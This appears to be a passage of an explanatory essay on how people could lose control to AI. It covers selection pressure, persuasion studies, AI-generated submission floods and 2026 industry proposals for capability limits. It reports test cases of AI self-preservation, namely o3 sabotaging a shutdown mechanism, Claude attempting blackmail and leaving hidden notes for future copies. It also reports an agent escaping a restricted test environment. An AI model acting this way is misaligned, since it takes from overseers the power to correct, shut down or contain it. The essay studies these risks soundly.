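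AIs have behaved this way in some tests. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down, and Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. Another Claude model, expecting to lose its memory, tried to leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. The testers designed these situations to look for bad behaviour, so we can't infer from the results how often it would happen in ordinary use.

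Omohundro's argument also assumes that an AI pursues its goal consistently. Hadfield and Koh report research that questions whether today's language models have stable preferences. They also explain that developers can't simply look up an AI's goals, because they train it by rewarding some results over others, and no set of rewards covers every situation, just as no employment contract does. Developers may find out what the AI has learned to pursue in a situation the rewards didn't cover only when it encounters one.

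Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, reached a similar conclusion in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) without assuming anything about how AIs reason. Natural selection requires only that variants differ, that their traits carry over to the next generation, and that those traits affect how widely each variant spreads. Suppose five companies sell AI assistants, and one is slightly better at making customers feel they can't manage without it. It gains users, its maker builds the next version from it, and rivals copy what worked. After several rounds, most assistants encourage dependence, though nobody intended this.

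However, selection doesn't have to favour selfish traits. People have bred dogs for thousands of years, and most dogs are friendlier to people than wolves are. Customers and regulators could likewise favour AIs that are honest and easy to switch off. But breeders can see which puppies bite, while buyers may not be able to tell what an AI does when nobody is checking.

### When markets would contain machines that spread

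In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) asked whether ordinary market forces would keep such variants rare. In their model, a machine that receives electricity e produces output f(e). It uses h of that output to make h copies of itself and the rest, f(e) − h, to make goods for people. Each machine lasts one round, so h = 1 keeps the number of machines steady. The supply of electricity is fixed.

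Suppose H machines produce 30√H units in total. People do best with 225 machines, which produce 450 units. Half of that replaces the machines and the other half goes to people. Now a copying error gives one machine an h of 1.01, so it makes 1% more copies than it needs to replace itself. After about 650 rounds it has about 650 descendants. They share the same electricity as the original machines, so each machine produces less. The growth stops at around 900 machines, which produce 900 units. Replacing them takes all 900 units, so people get nothing.

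Prices can prevent this if buyers can see exactly how each machine behaves. They will pay nothing for one that makes too many copies of itself, so a firm would lose money by running it at full power. The firm cuts the machine's electricity, the machine makes fewer copies, and the variant disappears. The same process usually makes markets serve customers even when every firm is selfish.

It fails if buyers can't see perfectly, however good their information is. As a variant gets closer to a normal machine, its advantage in spreading shrinks, but buyers' ability to detect and penalise it shrinks much faster. Suppose the penalty is 50 times the square of the advantage:

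| Extra copies per round | Growth lost through lower prices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | The variant dies out |
| 1% | 0.5% | The variant spreads |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | The variant spreads |

If buyers' information improved enough to raise the factor from 50 to 500, prices would stop the 1% variant but not the 0.1% one. Ely and Szentes prove that unless transparency is perfect, the only stable outcome in their model is for people to get nothing. So their work mostly supports Hendrycks's worry, even though people in the model can still unplug any machine.

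Real firms have a defence that the model leaves out. In the model, each machine loads its own software onto every machine it builds, and nobody can change that software. A company today can wipe a computer and install a clean copy of tested software, so a fault in one machine doesn't pass to the next. Governments could require companies to do this. The defence would weaken if AIs designed and trained their successors, because there might be no older version that anyone still wanted to use. Better monitoring would also give people more time, since a variant with a 0.1% advantage takes ten times as many rounds to spread as one with a 1% advantage.

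### How well AIs persuade people

If people keep the vote, AIs or their owners could still gain influence by changing voters' minds. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested AI persuasion on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Participants gave their opinion on one of 707 political issues, discussed it with one of 19 AI models that argued for a particular side, and then gave their opinion again.

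On average, a conversation with an AI model moved people by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, compared with people who had no conversation. The researchers estimated that the best combination of methods would move them by 15.9 points. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and instructing it to use certain tactics raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to each person had a much smaller effect. Models were most persuasive when they gave people many facts and claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

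Opinions about candidates seem harder to shift, at least in the United States. Before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to an AI that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, 2025). The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of around 10 points.

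These are large effects for a single conversation, but the researchers recruited the participants, and few people would choose to spend ten minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot. If 2% of voters did so and each moved by 9.4 points, the average opinion would shift by less than 0.2 points. Opposing campaigns could also use the same tools and cancel much of each other's effect. A company whose assistant already answered most people's questions about the news would have a much better opportunity to change opinions, because people would use it every day without expecting an argument.

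### Institutions that must read what they receive

AIs can also weaken people's influence by filling the channels people use to make themselves heard. In 2017, before AI could write convincing letters, the US Federal Communications Commission received over 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which governed how internet providers treat traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of the fake comments using simple software.

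Language models have made floods of written submissions harder to filter. In February 2023, the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to new stories after receiving about 500 machine-written ones in under three weeks, alongside 700 by people. In October 2025, the main free archive for computer-science papers stopped accepting survey articles and opinion pieces that had not already passed peer review, because AI had made them easy to produce. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a program that moves data across the internet, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after a stream of worthless AI-written ones. Courts have had to deal with hundreds of filings that cite cases an AI invented.

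In each of these cases, the flood of fakes harmed honest people even if nobody believed it. Suppose a planning office can read 1,000 letters, and 1,000 residents write to it. The office can read every letter. If AIs add 99,000 letters and the office reads 1,000 at random, it will read only about ten from residents. The office could require proof of identity or charge a fee, but these measures also put off some residents. It could also have an AI summarise all 100,000 letters, but then the residents' influence would depend on how well that AI distinguished real concerns from invented ones.

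Producing a lot of content doesn't always attract much attention. The music streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that fully AI-generated tracks made up more than half of its uploads on peak days in October but only 1% to 3% of streams. Even that small share of streams overstates their popularity, because up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically generated by software that plays songs to collect royalties.

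The comparison somewhat overstates human musicians' advantage. Streams include decades of famous old songs, whereas uploads are all new, and most new songs by people also find few listeners. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so we don't know how they would do otherwise. Still, a listener can easily ignore a million songs, unlike an official who must by law consider every comment. Human influence therefore seems safer where people choose what to pay attention to, and where whoever filters the choices works for them.

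### What people still hold

For now, only people vote, and the law treats AIs as property. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that forbid granting AIs legal personhood. An AI might still get some of the powers of a legal person indirectly. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law could let someone set up a company, write an agreement requiring the company to follow an AI's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. Courts have not settled whether this would work, and a legislature could rule it out.

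People also own the companies, chips and power stations that AIs run on, and voters have already used their power to stop data centres. If AIs gained the right to hold property, people would have to share the advantage of ownership. These powers only help if people use them, so Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to track how many major corporate decisions AIs make and how much money AIs spend unsupervised. A government could then notice that people were losing control while it could still reverse the loss.

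People also have power over the pace at which AI improves. Fortune (2026) reported in September that, according to OpenAI, people still set the company's research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. But agents had taken over so much troubleshooting that several teams no longer held office hours for it.

### The dispute over setting the pace

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on common limits and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models. As Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported, he wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. In the usual definition:

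perplexity = e^loss

The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. OpenAI reported scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. Since perplexity by this definition can't be less than 1, these scores must use a different scale, but lower is still better.

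Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a broader proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. These limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as writing that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If they are right, trustworthy AI advisers would not be enough to keep people in charge.

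They argued that companies need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. OpenAI said that in September it had paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

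Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that companies must not let AIs improve themselves without human oversight. But he thought that loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit, because it measures only the first stage of training, when a model learns from text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and learns from the results.

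*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, gives the figures he used to show the problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also warned that a company could easily evade the limit by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as able. If the rules limited only the first stage, companies would put more effort into the second, which he considers more likely to produce AIs that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan suggested also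 tracking a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

The two companies disagree more about what to measure than about whether to have limits. A single number probably can't capture how far AI exceeds people, since an AI can be far ahead of them in mathematics but behind them in running a kitchen. Using several measures would make cheating harder, but it would give companies more to argue about when one measure showed danger and the others didn't.

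Outsiders would also need to check the numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AIs do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. In an early attempt at outside review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the testers see confidential evidence but then redacted most of what they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

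A limit that a few companies set and check for themselves would keep people in control, but only a few people. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that people around the world should decide democratically what bounds to place on AI, but that it did not yet know how to design a process for this. Its November proposal also leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, without describing a process. Until governments provide one, the managers of a few AI companies will make most of that decision.
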